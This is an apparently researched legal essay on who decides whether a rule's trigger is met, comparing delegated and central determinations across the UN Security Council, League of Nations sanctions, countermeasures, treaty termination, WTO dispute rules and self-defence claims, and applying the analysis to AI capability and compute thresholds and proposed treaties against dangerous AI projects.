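# Who Decides When a Threshold Is Met: Delegated Determination of Triggers in International Law and AI Safety Rules

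## Triggers, determinations and who makes them

Many rules of international law apply only after a particular event, such as one state attacking another or a party to a treaty breaking it. Similarly, a growing number of rules on artificial intelligence (AI) apply only once a model turns out to be dangerous or a project big enough to produce such a model gets under way. Somebody has to decide whether the event has happened. In a domestic legal system, that is usually a judge or an official with no stake in the answer. But few courts can judge states without their consent, and AI companies write many of their own safety rules. In both settings, the decision often falls to the actor that gains or loses by it.

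Take the rule "if a dangerous AI project is under way, states may stop it". It leaves open who decides, and a drafter could fill the gap in at least three ways:

- If the council of member states decides that a dangerous AI project is under way, states may stop it.
- If a state decides that a dangerous AI project is under way, that state may stop it.
- If a state decides that a dangerous AI project is under way, that state may stop it, and the council afterwards reviews what it did.

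All three versions have the same trigger condition, the fact or event that must exist before a rule permits or requires an action. Here it is a dangerous AI project. The versions differ over the determination, the decision whether the trigger condition exists. A determination is central when one common body makes it for everyone, as when the council decides and its finding binds the members. It is delegated when the rule leaves it to each actor to whom the rule applies, as when each state decides.

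Reviewing a state's determination afterwards does not make it a central one, because the state has already acted on its own view. If it bombed a data centre that turns out to have held a weather model, a finding of error six months later will not undo the damage. *Article XII*, part of a draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It, still pairs state action with later review. The treaty is directed against superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at every cognitive task. Delegation also increases the number of deciders. When twenty states judge separately, any one of them can launch an attack even if the other nineteen disagree, whereas a council's no vote would hold all of them back.

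### The Security Council

The United Nations Security Council makes the best-known central determination. Under Article 39 of the United Nations Charter (Chapter VII), the Council determines whether there is a "threat to the peace, breach of the peace, or act of aggression". If it finds one, it may order sanctions under Article 41 or take military action under Article 42.

*Chapter V* of the United Nations Charter sets out the Security Council's voting rules. The Council has fifteen members. Five are permanent (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), and the General Assembly, in which every UN member sits, elects the other ten for two-year terms. Article 25 commits all UN members to carry out the Council's decisions. Decisions on non-procedural matters need nine votes, including "the concurring votes of the permanent members". Any permanent member can therefore veto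 a draft by voting against it, even if the other fourteen members support it. By long practice, an abstention does not count as a veto.

The drafters of the UN Charter never defined a "threat to the peace". According to *Is there a credibility gap at the heart of the UN Charter?* (Al-Jbori, 2026), they had in mind attacks by one state on another, but the Security Council later applied the term to apartheid in South Africa, the wars in the former Yugoslavia, the atrocities in Rwanda and the collapse of order in Haiti. The United Nations' *Actions with Respect to Threats to the Peace* adds general dangers, including terrorism and the spread of weapons of mass destruction. The Charter's text would not stop the Council from adding a dangerous AI project. The trigger is so loosely defined that almost everything depends on who gets to vote on whether it has been met.

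### Four powers

"Who decides?" covers four questions: who finds the facts, who judges whether those facts satisfy the rule, whether that judgement binds others, and who, if anyone, can review it after the actor has acted (ex post review). Suppose inspectors report that a site holds 100,000 advanced chips and has been running them at full capacity for two months. That is a finding of fact, but whether it amounts to a "dangerous AI project" is a judgement, and two honest people could accept the whole report and still disagree about it.

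UN practice deliberately separates finding facts from drawing conclusions. Under the UN General Assembly's *Declaration on Fact-finding by the United Nations* (1991), a mission's report should contain only "findings of a factual nature", and the body that sent the mission draws the conclusions. The OPCW, which oversees the ban on chemical weapons, has divided its inquiries in Syria further, with one team establishing whether somebody used a toxic chemical as a weapon and a separate team identifying who did.

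In a 2026 Ebola outbreak, the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) and Uganda supplied much of the evidence, and the Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO) decided whether it met the legal threshold. The International Health Regulations, a treaty on the spread of disease, give the Director-General the power to determine whether an outbreak is a "public health emergency of international concern". By 16 May there were eight laboratory-confirmed cases, 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths in the DRC's Ituri province, and two confirmed cases in Kampala. In WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), dated 17 May, the Director-General applied the treaty's definition point by point, finding that the event was extraordinary, that it put other states at risk through international spread, and that it called for a coordinated response.

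He could judge whether the threshold was met but could not bind countries to act on his advice. His statement advised every country against closing its borders or restricting travel. *What Travelers Need to Know About Returning to the United States*, a notice from the American public health agency CDC, describes an order that took effect the next day and barred certain foreigners who had been in the DRC, Uganda or South Sudan within the previous 21 days. Uganda also closed its border with the DRC, the German broadcaster DW reported. Even the formal "temporary recommendations" that follow such a declaration are only "non-binding advice", according to the definition that PAHO (2023), WHO's regional office for the Americas, reproduced.

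Review of the decision was even weaker. Directors-General had always convened an Emergency Committee of experts before declaring an emergency. This time the Director-General declared first, citing urgency. The committee met two days later and agreed with him, according to his remarks to reporters (WHO, 2026). If it had disagreed, it could only have advised him to change his mind.

The Security Council, by contrast, decides whether the threshold is met and binds states in a single vote, and the Charter provides no appeal. It gets its facts from UN staff, panels of experts, and whatever its members choose to disclose.

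### Permissive and restrictive triggers

A determination may concern a permissive or a restrictive trigger. A permissive trigger allows an actor to do what it otherwise may not do, as an armed attack allows the victim to use force. A restrictive trigger requires an actor to stop or add safeguards, as when a company has promised not to release a model that can help build a weapon until it has protections in place.

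The difference matters because it reverses the bias that self-interest creates. A state that already wants to destroy a rival's data centre gains from finding that the project inside is dangerous, so it will lean towards a false positive, finding a trigger met when it is not. A company that wants to sell its model gains from finding the model harmless, so it will lean towards a false negative, failing to find the trigger met when it is. Either can bias the finding without lying, by commissioning another test when a result is unwelcome and stopping when it is welcome.

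The same fact can serve as both kinds of trigger. If a laboratory's new model can design a pathogen, that may oblige the laboratory to withhold the model and, under the rule at the start of this section, entitle foreign states to act. The laboratory and a hostile government will then want to draw opposite conclusions from the same test results. Bias of this kind is only a tendency. A government that wants to avoid a fight may overlook a real attack, and a company may exaggerate its model's dangers if investors see danger as a sign of power.

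A central body can have the same problem. When the Security Council considers whether a permanent member has committed aggression, that member has a strong incentive to favour a false negative and can use its veto to secure one. Al-Jbori cites the war in Ukraine as the clearest example. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from votes on peaceful settlement, but not from votes on sanctions or force.

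### Thresholds for AI models

Restrictive triggers for AI fall mainly on frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Several of them have published a safety framework, a policy stating which capabilities require which safeguards. The trigger condition in such a policy is a capability threshold, the level of a dangerous ability at which the framework, or a law, requires more protection. A threshold might be "the model gives a person without training substantial help in making a biological weapon". To apply it, the developer's staff run tests, called evaluations, and decide whether the results amount to "substantial help". If the same company runs the tests and judges the results, and nobody else can overrule it, it holds all the powers described above.

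Other rules use the amount of computation that went into a model. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication of the kind a computer performs on numbers with a decimal point. Training compute is the total number of such operations in a training run. For the usual kind of language model there is a rough formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × (number of parameters) × (number of tokens)

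Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^11 × 10^13, or 6 × 10^24 FLOP. (FLOP per second, a different quantity, measures how fast a chip works.)

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), a draft text, bases its rules on computing power. States would agree not to develop AI systems beyond a "Moratorium Threshold" and to regulate systems that reach a separate "Danger Threshold".

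A compute threshold requires far less judgement than a capability threshold. A developer can estimate the total before training begins, and an inspector with access to the records can check the sum. But FLOP measure computation rather than danger, and as training methods improve, a run below the threshold can produce a model that once needed a run above it. Somebody also has to interpret which operations count. The draft treaty's definitions count only "single-precision (32-bit)" operations, while developers now do most of their training arithmetic in 16-bit or 8-bit formats, so a literal reading would leave most of a modern run out of the total.

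### Why rule-makers delegate

One reason to let interested actors decide, even if they may lean towards convenient answers, is that a council needs time to meet, hear evidence and vote. Article 51 of the Charter therefore lets a state under armed attack defend itself at once, provided it reports to the Security Council immediately, and the right lasts until the Council has taken the measures needed. People who want states to be free to act against AI projects also cite the need for speed. Their argument is stronger for a system that is already running than for one still under construction, because a large data centre takes a year or more to build and a big training run lasts weeks or months, which leaves time for a council to meet.

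The need to protect secret intelligence is another reason. A government may know about a hidden project only because it has an agent inside or can read the builders' messages. If it shows its proof to a council, it risks revealing how it knows to the target, which may have allies on the council. The council will also struggle to collect its own proof. Under the 1991 declaration on fact-finding, a UN mission needs the prior consent of the state it is to visit, subject to the Charter, and a government with something to hide has good reason to refuse. But a state that cannot show its evidence beforehand may be no more willing to show it to a reviewer later.

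The Security Council can also be deadlocked by a veto. *Living with the Veto* (2026), a study by the research organisation Security Council Report, counts 320 vetoes by the permanent members up to the end of 2025, on 264 drafts and amendments. The Soviet Union and Russia cast 155 of these and the United States 94. Vetoes have become more frequent, with 47 in the ten years to 2024 against 36 in the twenty-five years before that. These counts leave out drafts that nobody put to a vote because a veto was certain. Even drafts with broad support can be vetoed. On 30 October 2026 Russia blocked an American draft on Western Sahara that had eleven votes in favour, according to The Rio Times' *Russia Vetoes US Sahara Draft Backed by 11* (2026).

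A veto can stop the Security Council from gathering facts as well as from making a determination. In September 2026 Russia and China vetoed another draft that had eleven votes, which would have extended the mandate of the experts who monitor UN sanctions on Iran. They argued that the sanctions had already lapsed. The American delegate replied that the Council was losing its main source of impartial reporting on violations, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026). Since 2022 the General Assembly has debated each veto within ten working days. Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026) describes the debate on this veto, held on 1 October. The Assembly can make recommendations, but it cannot override a veto or bind states.

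Al-Jbori concludes from such cases that Article 39 now works less as a legal standard than as "a voting outcome". He overstates this a little when he writes that the Council never found that Syria met the threshold, since in resolution 2118 of 2013 it called the use of chemical weapons there a threat to international peace and security. His broader point stands, because the Council made that finding only when all five permanent members accepted it. Whether this is an argument for delegation depends on what one thinks the veto is for. Its designers meant it partly to let the great powers stop one another from overreaching, and a rule that lets each state act alone avoids the deadlock by removing that check.

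The last reason is that powerful states will not be bound by a judgement they did not share in. In 1945, China, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States declared that permanent members of the Security Council could not be expected to accept a duty to act "in consequence of a decision in which they had not concurred". When smaller states objected, the American senator Tom Connally told them they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto, but also that they had torn up the Charter, and he ripped up his copy of the draft in front of them. The smaller states gave way and accepted a duty to obey a Council that could never bind the five permanent members against their will. Where a treaty creates no such council, nobody else's finding binds any state without its consent, so every state has the protection that the five reserved for themselves.

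## Each state judges for itself, at its own risk

A state that thinks another has broken a treaty often has no court to go to, since even the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the main court of the UN, needs the consent of both states to hear a case. When no court can hear the case, the complaining state interprets the treaty itself, decides whether it was breached and chooses how to respond. The lawyer Leo Gross named this practice autointerpretation in *States as Organs of International Law and the Problem of Autointerpretation*, an essay in Lipsky's *Law and Politics in the World Community* (1953).

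Gross accepted that each state has a right to interpret the law when no authority exists to do it for all of them, but he denied that such an interpretation is a decision. Suppose Norway concludes that Iceland has broken a fishing treaty, and Iceland concludes that it has not. Norway may act on its view, but Iceland does not have to accept it, and neither does a court that hears the case later. Gross was writing for a volume on Hans Kelsen, a legal philosopher who regarded a state that punishes a breach as an organ of the international legal order, much as a bailiff is an organ of a domestic one. Gross's distinction exposes a weakness in this comparison, because a bailiff carries out somebody else's judgment and Norway would be carrying out its own.

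The best-known judicial statement of the same idea came from a dispute over Pan Am flights. In 1978 Pan Am wanted to fly from the American West Coast to Paris and move its passengers to a smaller plane in London. France objected that its air agreement with the United States did not allow the change of plane. On 3 May French police surrounded a Pan Am plane at Orly airport and stopped the passengers from getting off. The American aviation regulator responded by ordering a stop to Air France's three weekly flights to Los Angeles, but the day before the order was due to take effect, the two governments agreed to arbitrate.

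The arbitrators decided the Air Services case that December, finding that Pan Am could change planes and that the United States had been entitled to react. They wrote that in present-day international law "each State establishes for itself its legal situation vis-à-vis other States". They made an exception for treaties that create their own machinery for settling such questions. States have tried several times to build that machinery, and the League of Nations was the most ambitious early attempt.

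### A trigger without a decider

Members of the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, promised in its Covenant to take serious disputes to arbitration or to the League's Council, and not to go to war until three months after the result. Under Article 16, a member that went to war in breach of these promises would "ipso facto", by that very fact, have committed an act of war against all the other members, which had to cut off its trade and finance immediately. The article, quoted in full in Finch (1922), *Proposed Amendments to the Covenant of the League of Nations*, did not say who would decide whether a member had broken its promises.

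A government that starts a war usually claims self-defense, so somebody has to reject that claim before the sanctions can begin, even though the words "ipso facto" suggest that the breach would be obvious to everyone.

Delegates to the League's Assembly, where every member had a seat, argued about this gap in its first two sessions. *Economic Sanctions and International Security*, a law review article written soon after the Locarno treaties of 1925, describes the debate. Edvard Beneš of Czechoslovakia maintained that only the Council could find a breach and order members to impose penalties. Carlo Schanzer of Italy agreed that it would be dangerous for each state to decide for itself when to start a blockade. The Dutch delegate wanted every state to judge freely, and was supported by the British delegate and by Robert Cecil, who represented South Africa. Cecil thought, however, that members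 would be morally bound to act together once the Council had told them the time had come. The Japanese delegate wanted sovereign states to make their own decisions, but wanted the Council to centralise the execution so that they acted in unison.

The Assembly adopted the Dutch view on 4 October 1921, in the fourth of nineteen resolutions on economic sanctions (reprinted by a New Zealand newspaper in 1935 under the headline *Economic Sanctions*). Each member had a duty "to decide for itself whether a breach of the Covenant has been committed". Under the same resolution, a member that neglected its duties under Article 16 would itself break the treaty. The Council could give an opinion, circulate its reasons, recommend a starting date and invite members to act, but no member had to agree with it.

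Article 16 contained a restrictive trigger, since it required members to stop trading with the aggressor, so a member with a lot of trade to lose had a reason to find that no breach had occurred. The Swedish government also warned that a great power under blockade might occupy a smaller neighbour to protect its economic interests. The Scandinavian countries wanted the Council to be able to exempt members for whom taking part would be dangerous. The trigger was also permissive, because the third resolution entitled members to resort to acts of war against the covenant-breaker.

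The Assembly tried to make the determination more centralised. On 5 October 1921 it adopted an amendment under which the Council would "give an opinion whether or not a breach of the Covenant has taken place". The votes of the state accused of going to war and of its victim would not count, which amounts to compulsory recusal. Too few members ratified the amendment for it to come into force, although the Assembly recommended it as provisional guidance in the meantime. Had it come into force, an aggressor could not have blocked the Council's finding, but the finding would have been only an opinion that every other member was free to ignore.

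Article 15, which covered the settlement of disputes, already excluded the disputants' votes. Under it, the Assembly adopted a resolution against Japan in February 1933 over the seizure of Manchuria. Japan alone voted against, and its vote did not count. It announced its withdrawal from the League a month later, according to the US State Department's *The Covenant of the League of Nations (Art. 1 to 26)*. But neither Japan nor China had declared war, and no member treated the seizure as a war that triggered Article 16, so Japan faced no League sanctions.

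### Italy and the Soviet Union

Members did apply Article 16 against Italy. Italian troops invaded Ethiopia on 3 October 1935, and on 7 October the members of the Council found that Italy had gone to war in violation of the Covenant. Before sanctions began, some people had argued that Italy could block such a finding because it sat on the Council, which needed unanimity, and Article 16, unlike Article 15, had no clause disregarding a disputant's vote.

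Nobody needed a Council decision. White recounts in *The League of Nations, autonomy and collective security* that fourteen members of the Council each expressed an opinion, and the delegations in the Assembly then recorded whether they agreed. Italy, Austria and Hungary dissented. Beneš, now President of the Assembly, had once argued that only the Council could find a breach, but he had to explain that "no organ of the League has the power to decide" the matter for all members. Their obligation to act came directly from the Covenant.

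In this case delegation made the League more effective, because there was no collective decision for Italy to veto. About fifty states imposed economic sanctions. But Austria and Hungary judged differently and went on trading with Italy, and no League body could overrule them. The sanctions also left out oil, which the Italian army needed most. Italy conquered Ethiopia, and members lifted the sanctions on 15 July 1936. The League had identified the aggressor within days, so a binding Council finding would not obviously have saved Ethiopia unless members had also been willing to accept the consequences of harsher measures. White notes that a majority of the Assembly later turned the duty to impose sanctions into an option.

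The expulsion of the Soviet Union worked differently, because the Covenant gave the Council itself the power to expel a member if all the other members represented on the Council agreed. The accused therefore had no vote. Soviet forces attacked Finland on 30 November 1939. On 14 December the Assembly found that the Soviet Union had broken the Covenant, and the Council declared the same day that it was no longer a member. China, Greece and Yugoslavia abstained, and Iran and Peru were absent. The abstentions did not block the expulsion, because by League practice an abstention did not break unanimity.

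The Soviet Union had a permanent seat on the League Council when the League expelled it. A permanent member of the UN Security Council could not be expelled in this way, since expulsion from the UN requires a Security Council recommendation, which the accused could veto. The League's central determination still did little for Finland. It ended the Soviet Union's membership, but members did not follow it with sanctions like those on Italy.

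### Countermeasures

The UN Charter replaced Article 16 with the Security Council's powers, but the Council deals with threats to peace, not every breach, so a state still has to rely on its own judgement in most cases. The International Law Commission (ILC), a group of lawyers whom the UN General Assembly elects to codify international law, adopted articles on state responsibility in 2001 that set out how a state may act on that judgement. The articles are not a treaty, but courts often use them as evidence of the law that binds all states.

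Articles 49 to 54 deal with countermeasures. A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act, short of force, taken to make a wrongdoing state comply. If a treaty obliges France to let American airlines land, France normally breaks it by turning them away. Turning them away can become lawful if the United States has broken an obligation to France. France would have to proceed as follows:

1. It establishes that the United States has committed a wrong against it. It may act only to bring the United States back into compliance, not to punish it.
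2. It calls on the United States to stop the wrong and repair the damage.
3. It gives notice that it has decided to take countermeasures, and offers to negotiate.
4. It chooses a measure in proportion to the injury, taking into account how serious the wrong is and what rights are at stake. As far as possible, it should be able to resume its own obligations afterwards. It may not use force, violate fundamental human rights or seize diplomats.
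5. It ends the measure when the United States complies. It must suspend the measure earlier if the wrongful act has stopped and the dispute is before a court that can make a binding decision, unless the United States fails to take part in the proceedings in good faith.

France can skip the notice and the offer to negotiate if it needs to take "urgent countermeasures" to preserve its rights. The ILC gives the example of freezing bank assets, where notice would defeat the purpose because the other state can move its money within hours. The exception covers temporary protective steps, and France must still be responding to a real breach.

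Article 54 concerns states that are not themselves injured but have an interest in the obligation, as all states have in the ban on genocide. The ILC found too little consistent practice to decide whether these states, too, may take countermeasures. It wrote only that they may take "lawful measures", which leaves the question open.

The conditions sound objective, but the state that wants to act also applies them. The ILC's commentary to Article 49 therefore adds the own-risk rule, under which a state may act on its own determination but is legally responsible if it was wrong. If the arbitrators in the Air Services case had found that France was right about the change of planes, an American ban on Air France would have been a breach, even if the regulator had sincerely believed that France was wrong. The arbitrators remarked that each state establishes its own legal situation, but the ILC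 warned against reading this to mean that the United States could have acted lawfully whether or not France was in breach.

Proportionality leaves more room for honest error. The arbitrators in the Air Services case thought it could be judged only approximately. They compared the airlines' losses but also considered the principle at stake, which for the United States was its position under many similar air agreements. They concluded that the American measures were not clearly disproportionate, and added that countermeasures should be "a wager on the wisdom, not on the weakness of the other Party".

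The own-risk rule deters a reckless state only if somebody is likely to find that it was wrong. As an invented example, a government might see a 30% chance that it has misjudged the breach and a 10% chance that a tribunal will ever hear the case. If the two chances are independent, and a losing government would pay for all the damage, it should expect to pay 0.3 × 0.1, or 3%, of the damage it does. This gives it little reason to be careful. The difficulty of finding a tribunal is real, even though these figures are not.

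A government may still fear retaliation more than a lawsuit. If France is innocent, or thinks it is, it will regard American countermeasures as a new wrong and may respond with countermeasures of its own. The risk of retaliation can make a government hesitate to act on weak evidence, but it deters strong states less than weak ones. Retaliation can also turn one misjudgement into a series of reprisals.

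The rule also does little about false negatives. A state that overlooks a breach against itself only loses a chance to respond, so there is no reason for the law of countermeasures to punish the mistake. But League members had a duty to act, and a member that wrongly found no breach violated the Covenant. Even so, no court ever held a member responsible for staying out of the sanctions on Italy.

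### Ending a treaty for material breach

A countermeasure suspends an obligation for a time and leaves the treaty in force. A state that wants to suspend or end the treaty itself needs a material breach, a violation serious enough to entitle other parties to do so. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties recognises two forms: rejecting the treaty without a legal ground, and violating a provision essential to its object or purpose. (The phrase became famous in 2002, when the Security Council applied it to Iraq's disarmament duties, but those came from Council resolutions.)

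If a treaty has only two parties, the victim may invoke the breach to suspend or end it. If it has more, the others can suspend or end it by unanimous agreement, either for the offender alone or for everyone. A party that the breach specially affects may suspend the treaty between itself and the offender. Any other party may suspend its own obligations if the breach "radically changes the position of every party". Disarmament treaties are the usual example, because one party's secret weapons can make it unsafe for all the rest to remain disarmed. Neither kind of party can end the treaty for everyone by itself.

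Under Article 65, a party cannot simply declare the treaty dead. It must notify the other parties in writing of what it proposes to do and why, and give them at least three months to object, except in cases of special urgency. If nobody objects, it may go ahead. If anybody does, the parties have to look for a solution through negotiation, mediation, arbitration or another peaceful method. After twelve months without a solution, a party can start conciliation, but the conciliators' report does not bind anyone. (Claims that a treaty conflicts with a fundamental norm, such as the ban on genocide, can go to the ICJ instead.)

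The procedure slows a delegated determination and exposes the reasons for it, but it produces a central determination only if the parties agree on who will make one. Hungary and Slovakia agreed on the ICJ, whose 1997 judgment in the Gabčíkovo–Nagymaros case shows how badly two governments can judge their own positions.

In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia signed a treaty to build a joint system of dams on the Danube. Hungary stopped work at Nagymaros in May 1989, citing danger to the environment and to Budapest's drinking water, and later abandoned its part of the project. Czechoslovakia then built a substitute on its own territory, known as Variant C, to divert the river without Hungary. On 19 May 1992 Hungary gave notice that it would terminate the treaty on 25 May. Czechoslovakia dammed the river that October, and Slovakia took over the project when Czechoslovakia split up.

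Hungary argued that Variant C was a material breach, but the ICJ held by eleven votes to four that Hungary's notice had not ended the 1977 treaty. When Hungary gave six days' notice in May 1992, Czechoslovakia was still only building, and it did not break the treaty until it diverted the water in October. The Vienna Convention did not directly govern the treaty, because it entered into force for the two countries only later, but both sides accepted that its procedural articles broadly reflected customary law. The judges called Hungary's termination premature and added that Hungary had prejudiced its right to terminate by breaking the treaty first.

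Hungary had also pleaded necessity, a defence for a state that breaks an obligation in order to escape a grave and imminent peril. The judges held that a state relying on necessity is "not the sole judge" of whether the conditions exist. They accepted that Hungary's environmental worries were sincere, but found the dangers too uncertain or too distant to justify abandoning the work in 1989.

Czechoslovakia's justification for its diversion, Variant C, also failed. The judges agreed that Hungary had committed a prior wrong and that Czechoslovakia had asked it to resume work, which met two conditions for countermeasures. But Variant C took between 80 and 90% of the Danube's water along the shared stretch and deprived Hungary of its fair share of the river. The judges held that this was out of proportion to the injury, and ruled by ten votes to five that Czechoslovakia had not been entitled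 to put Variant C into operation.

Each government had judged the matter in its own favour, and each was wrong on an important point. The judgment came more than eight years after Hungary first stopped work and almost five years after Czechoslovakia diverted the river. The judges could not restore the position of 1989. They told the two countries to negotiate how to achieve the treaty's aims with the dam that now existed.

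### The trade rule against judging alone

Article 23 of the World Trade Organization's (WTO) dispute rules, in force since 1995, goes further than slowing such determinations down. It forbids a member seeking redress to decide for itself that another member has violated WTO law. The member must bring a case before a panel of trade experts, and its determination must be consistent with the findings in a report adopted by the Dispute Settlement Body, on which all members sit. If the loser does not comply, the winner needs the Body's authorisation to retaliate. The Body adopts reports and authorises retaliation unless every member present objects, so the loser cannot block either step alone.

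The ban was aimed mainly at the United States. Section 301 of its Trade Act of 1974 allows the US Trade Representative, the president's chief trade official, to investigate foreign practices and impose tariffs in response. Other governments complained that this made the United States prosecutor and judge in its own disputes. The European Communities challenged the law at the WTO, and a panel reported in December 1999.

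The panel was concerned about a statutory deadline that required the Trade Representative to determine, within eighteen months of opening an investigation, whether a foreign government was denying the United States its rights. WTO proceedings could take longer, so American law allowed the official to find a violation before the WTO did. The United States replied that the Trade Representative did not have to use this power. The panel held that reserving the power was, on its face, inconsistent with Article 23, because a threat does damage before anyone carries it out. A small country may give in to a powerful one, and a company may stop exporting to a market where a sudden tariff could shut it out.

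Even so, the United States won the case. Its government had told Congress when the WTO was founded that it would base such determinations on adopted WTO findings, and it repeated this to the panel. The panel interpreted Article 23 broadly, but its ruling for the United States rested partly on these undertakings, which it held had removed the threat. It added that its conclusion would no longer stand if the United States abandoned them.

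The system depended on a working appeal court. A party that loses before a panel can appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body, and the Dispute Settlement Body cannot adopt the panel's report until the appeal is over. The United States blocked the appointment of new Appellate Body members, complaining that the body had exceeded its powers, and since December 2019 the body has had too few members to hear a case. A losing state can now file an appeal that nobody will decide, which trade lawyers call "appealing into the void". The winning state then has a favourable panel report but no adopted finding, so under Article 23 it still may not treat the violation as established or retaliate.

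In September 2020, a WTO panel ruled against US tariffs on China. The United States had imposed them under Section 301 without waiting for a WTO ruling, on the ground that most of the Chinese practices at issue lay outside WTO rules. It appealed the following month, and the panel's report has not been adopted. Article 23 bars members from determining for themselves that another member has broken WTO rules, but the appeal in effect let the United States block the WTO's own determination.

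The ban remains more useful among members that have accepted a substitute. China, the European Union, Japan and others have agreed to send appeals in disputes among themselves to arbitrators, whose awards bind them. The United States and India have not joined. A complainant that respects Article 23 may wait indefinitely if the other member refuses arbitration.

In 2021 the European Union amended its trade enforcement regulation so that it could retaliate if a panel had ruled in its favour and the other side had appealed to the defunct WTO Appellate Body and refused arbitration. The European Commission defended the change by citing the general law of countermeasures. That defence faces a difficulty because, under an exception in the Air Services award, a state does not judge for itself where a treaty has created machinery to do so. Article 23 has no clause releasing members when that machinery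 stops working, and a losing party still has a formal right to appeal. In the EU's favour, the ILC's articles relax the limits on countermeasures when the wrongdoer fails to use the agreed dispute procedure in good faith.

The Union has the stronger argument on bias, though not clearly on the text, because it would be acting on an independent panel's findings. It would still be acting at its own risk, since the target could challenge the retaliation under Article 23. If the Union lost before the panel, it too could block the ruling by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the appeal.

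## Self-defence and Security Council authorisations to use force

A state may not use force as a countermeasure to a breach. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits force between states. The Charter's two main exceptions are self-defence under Article 51 and action that the Security Council has authorised under Chapter VII. A government that pleads self-defence initially decides for itself whether an attack has taken place. Governments have also claimed the right to decide when an old Council authorisation applies, most famously before the invasion of Iraq in 2003.

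### The attacked state decides first

Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". The attacked state first decides whether an attack has occurred, but it must immediately report its actions to the Council, and its right lasts only until the Council "has taken measures necessary to maintain international peace and security". Customary law also requires the force to be necessary and proportionate.

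Article 51 leaves open who decides whether the Council has done enough to end a state's right of self-defence. When Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from the United Kingdom in April 1982, the Council demanded in Resolution 502 that Argentina withdraw. Argentina stayed, and Britain argued that the demand had therefore not ended its right of self-defence. In June, Britain and the United States vetoed a draft resolution calling for an immediate ceasefire, and British troops retook the islands. Iran has since made a similar claim against Israel. In a letter circulated by the United Nations, it reserved the right to keep defending itself for as long as the Council "fails to discharge its primary responsibility".

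Courts have been stricter than governments about what counts as self-defence. In the early 1980s the United States armed and trained the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, and had the country's harbours mined. American officials said they were defending El Salvador, where Nicaragua was supplying weapons to rebels. Nicaragua sued at the ICJ. The United States refused to take part after losing an argument about jurisdiction, but the judges examined its self-defence claim and rejected it in 1986 by twelve votes to three.

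The judges held that only the gravest uses of force are armed attacks. Sending an armed band across a border can qualify if the raid is on the scale of an attack by a regular army, but supplying weapons to rebels does not. They also held that a state under attack must itself declare that it is a victim and ask for help, and that an ally may not use force in its defence "on the basis of its own assessment of the situation". El Salvador made its declaration only in August 1984, long after the American operations had begun. Those operations also started months after El Salvador's army had beaten back the rebels' main offensive, so the judges did not accept that they were necessary. The United States had sent the Council no report under Article 51, which the judges treated as evidence that it had not believed it was acting in self-defence.

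In collective self-defence, at least two governments must determine that an armed attack has occurred. This restrains an ally looking for a reason to fight, but only weakly if the supposed victim depends on that ally for money or weapons.

In the Oil Platforms case (2003), the ICJ required the United States to prove that Iran was responsible for the attacks to which it had responded with force. In October 1987, during the war between Iran and Iraq, a missile hit the Sea Isle City, a Kuwaiti tanker flying the American flag. The American navy attacked Iranian oil platforms three days later. In April 1988 the American warship Samuel B. Roberts struck a mine, and the navy attacked more platforms. The court found the evidence about the missile insufficient and the evidence about the mine "highly suggestive, but not conclusive". It also noted that the United States had never complained to Iran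 about military activity on the platforms, which made it hard to believe that destroying them was necessary. The court rejected the American argument that a government should have some discretion in judging what its defence requires, and called the test of necessity "strict and objective".

Neither judgment helped the winner much. The United States vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply with the Nicaragua judgment. Iran waited sixteen years and received no compensation, because the ICJ had jurisdiction only under a 1955 treaty on friendship and commerce and found that the attacks had not interrupted any trade the treaty protected. Neither country could bring the same case today, because the United States withdrew its general consent to the court's jurisdiction after the Nicaragua case began, and the 1955 treaty ended in 2019.

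### The strikes on Iran

On 13 June 2025, Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites, missile facilities and people working on the nuclear programme. In *Identical letters dated 17 June 2025 from the Permanent Representative of Israel*, Danon and Sa'ar (2025), Israel's UN ambassador and foreign minister, told the Security Council that Iran had secretly accelerated its work on a bomb. They called this an "existential and imminent threat" and the operation "the last window of opportunity" to prevent it. They also wrote of an "ongoing armed conflict" and recalled that Iran had fired hundreds of missiles at Israel in April and October 2024.

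The claim about the bomb depends on what "imminent" means. Many lawyers accept anticipatory self-defence, in which a state strikes first because an attack is about to happen. Fewer accept preventive self-defence, against a danger that has yet to take shape. Iran had no nuclear weapon in June 2025, so no nuclear attack was about to happen. Israel was in effect measuring imminence by the time it had left to stop the programme. This is partly reasonable, because a country that waits for a hostile government to finish a bomb may be unable to act afterwards. But it replaces an event that others can observe with a forecast based on secret intelligence.

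The missiles Iran fired at Israel in 2024 were a real attack, but the last large salvo came eight months before the strikes, and in the Nicaragua case the International Court of Justice counted a delay of months against the United States. Supporters of the strikes reply that Israel and Iran had never stopped fighting, partly through armed groups that Iran supports, and that a state at war does not need a new attack to justify each operation.

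American aircraft bombed the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June 2025. Dorothy Shea, the American chargé d'affaires, reported the strikes to the Security Council in *Letter dated 27 June 2025 from the Chargé d'affaires a.i* (United Nations, 2025). She claimed collective self-defence of Israel and wrote that the threat had to be seen in the light of more than four decades of Iranian attacks. She mentioned close coordination with Israel but no Israeli request for help, although the Nicaragua judgment requires such a request.

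Iran's ambassador, Amir Saeid Iravani, answered in the United Nations' *Letter dated 30 June 2025 from the Permanent Representative* (2025) that Iran had attacked neither country, so there was nothing to defend against. He correctly cited the Nicaragua and Oil Platforms cases for the rule that self-defence requires an armed attack, but he overstated the case law when he added that the ICJ had consistently ruled out force against future threats. The judges in the Nicaragua case expressly left open whether a state may respond to an imminent attack. A 2005 judgment on Uganda's invasion of the Congo supports him better, because the judges held that Article 51 does not allow force to protect "perceived security interests".

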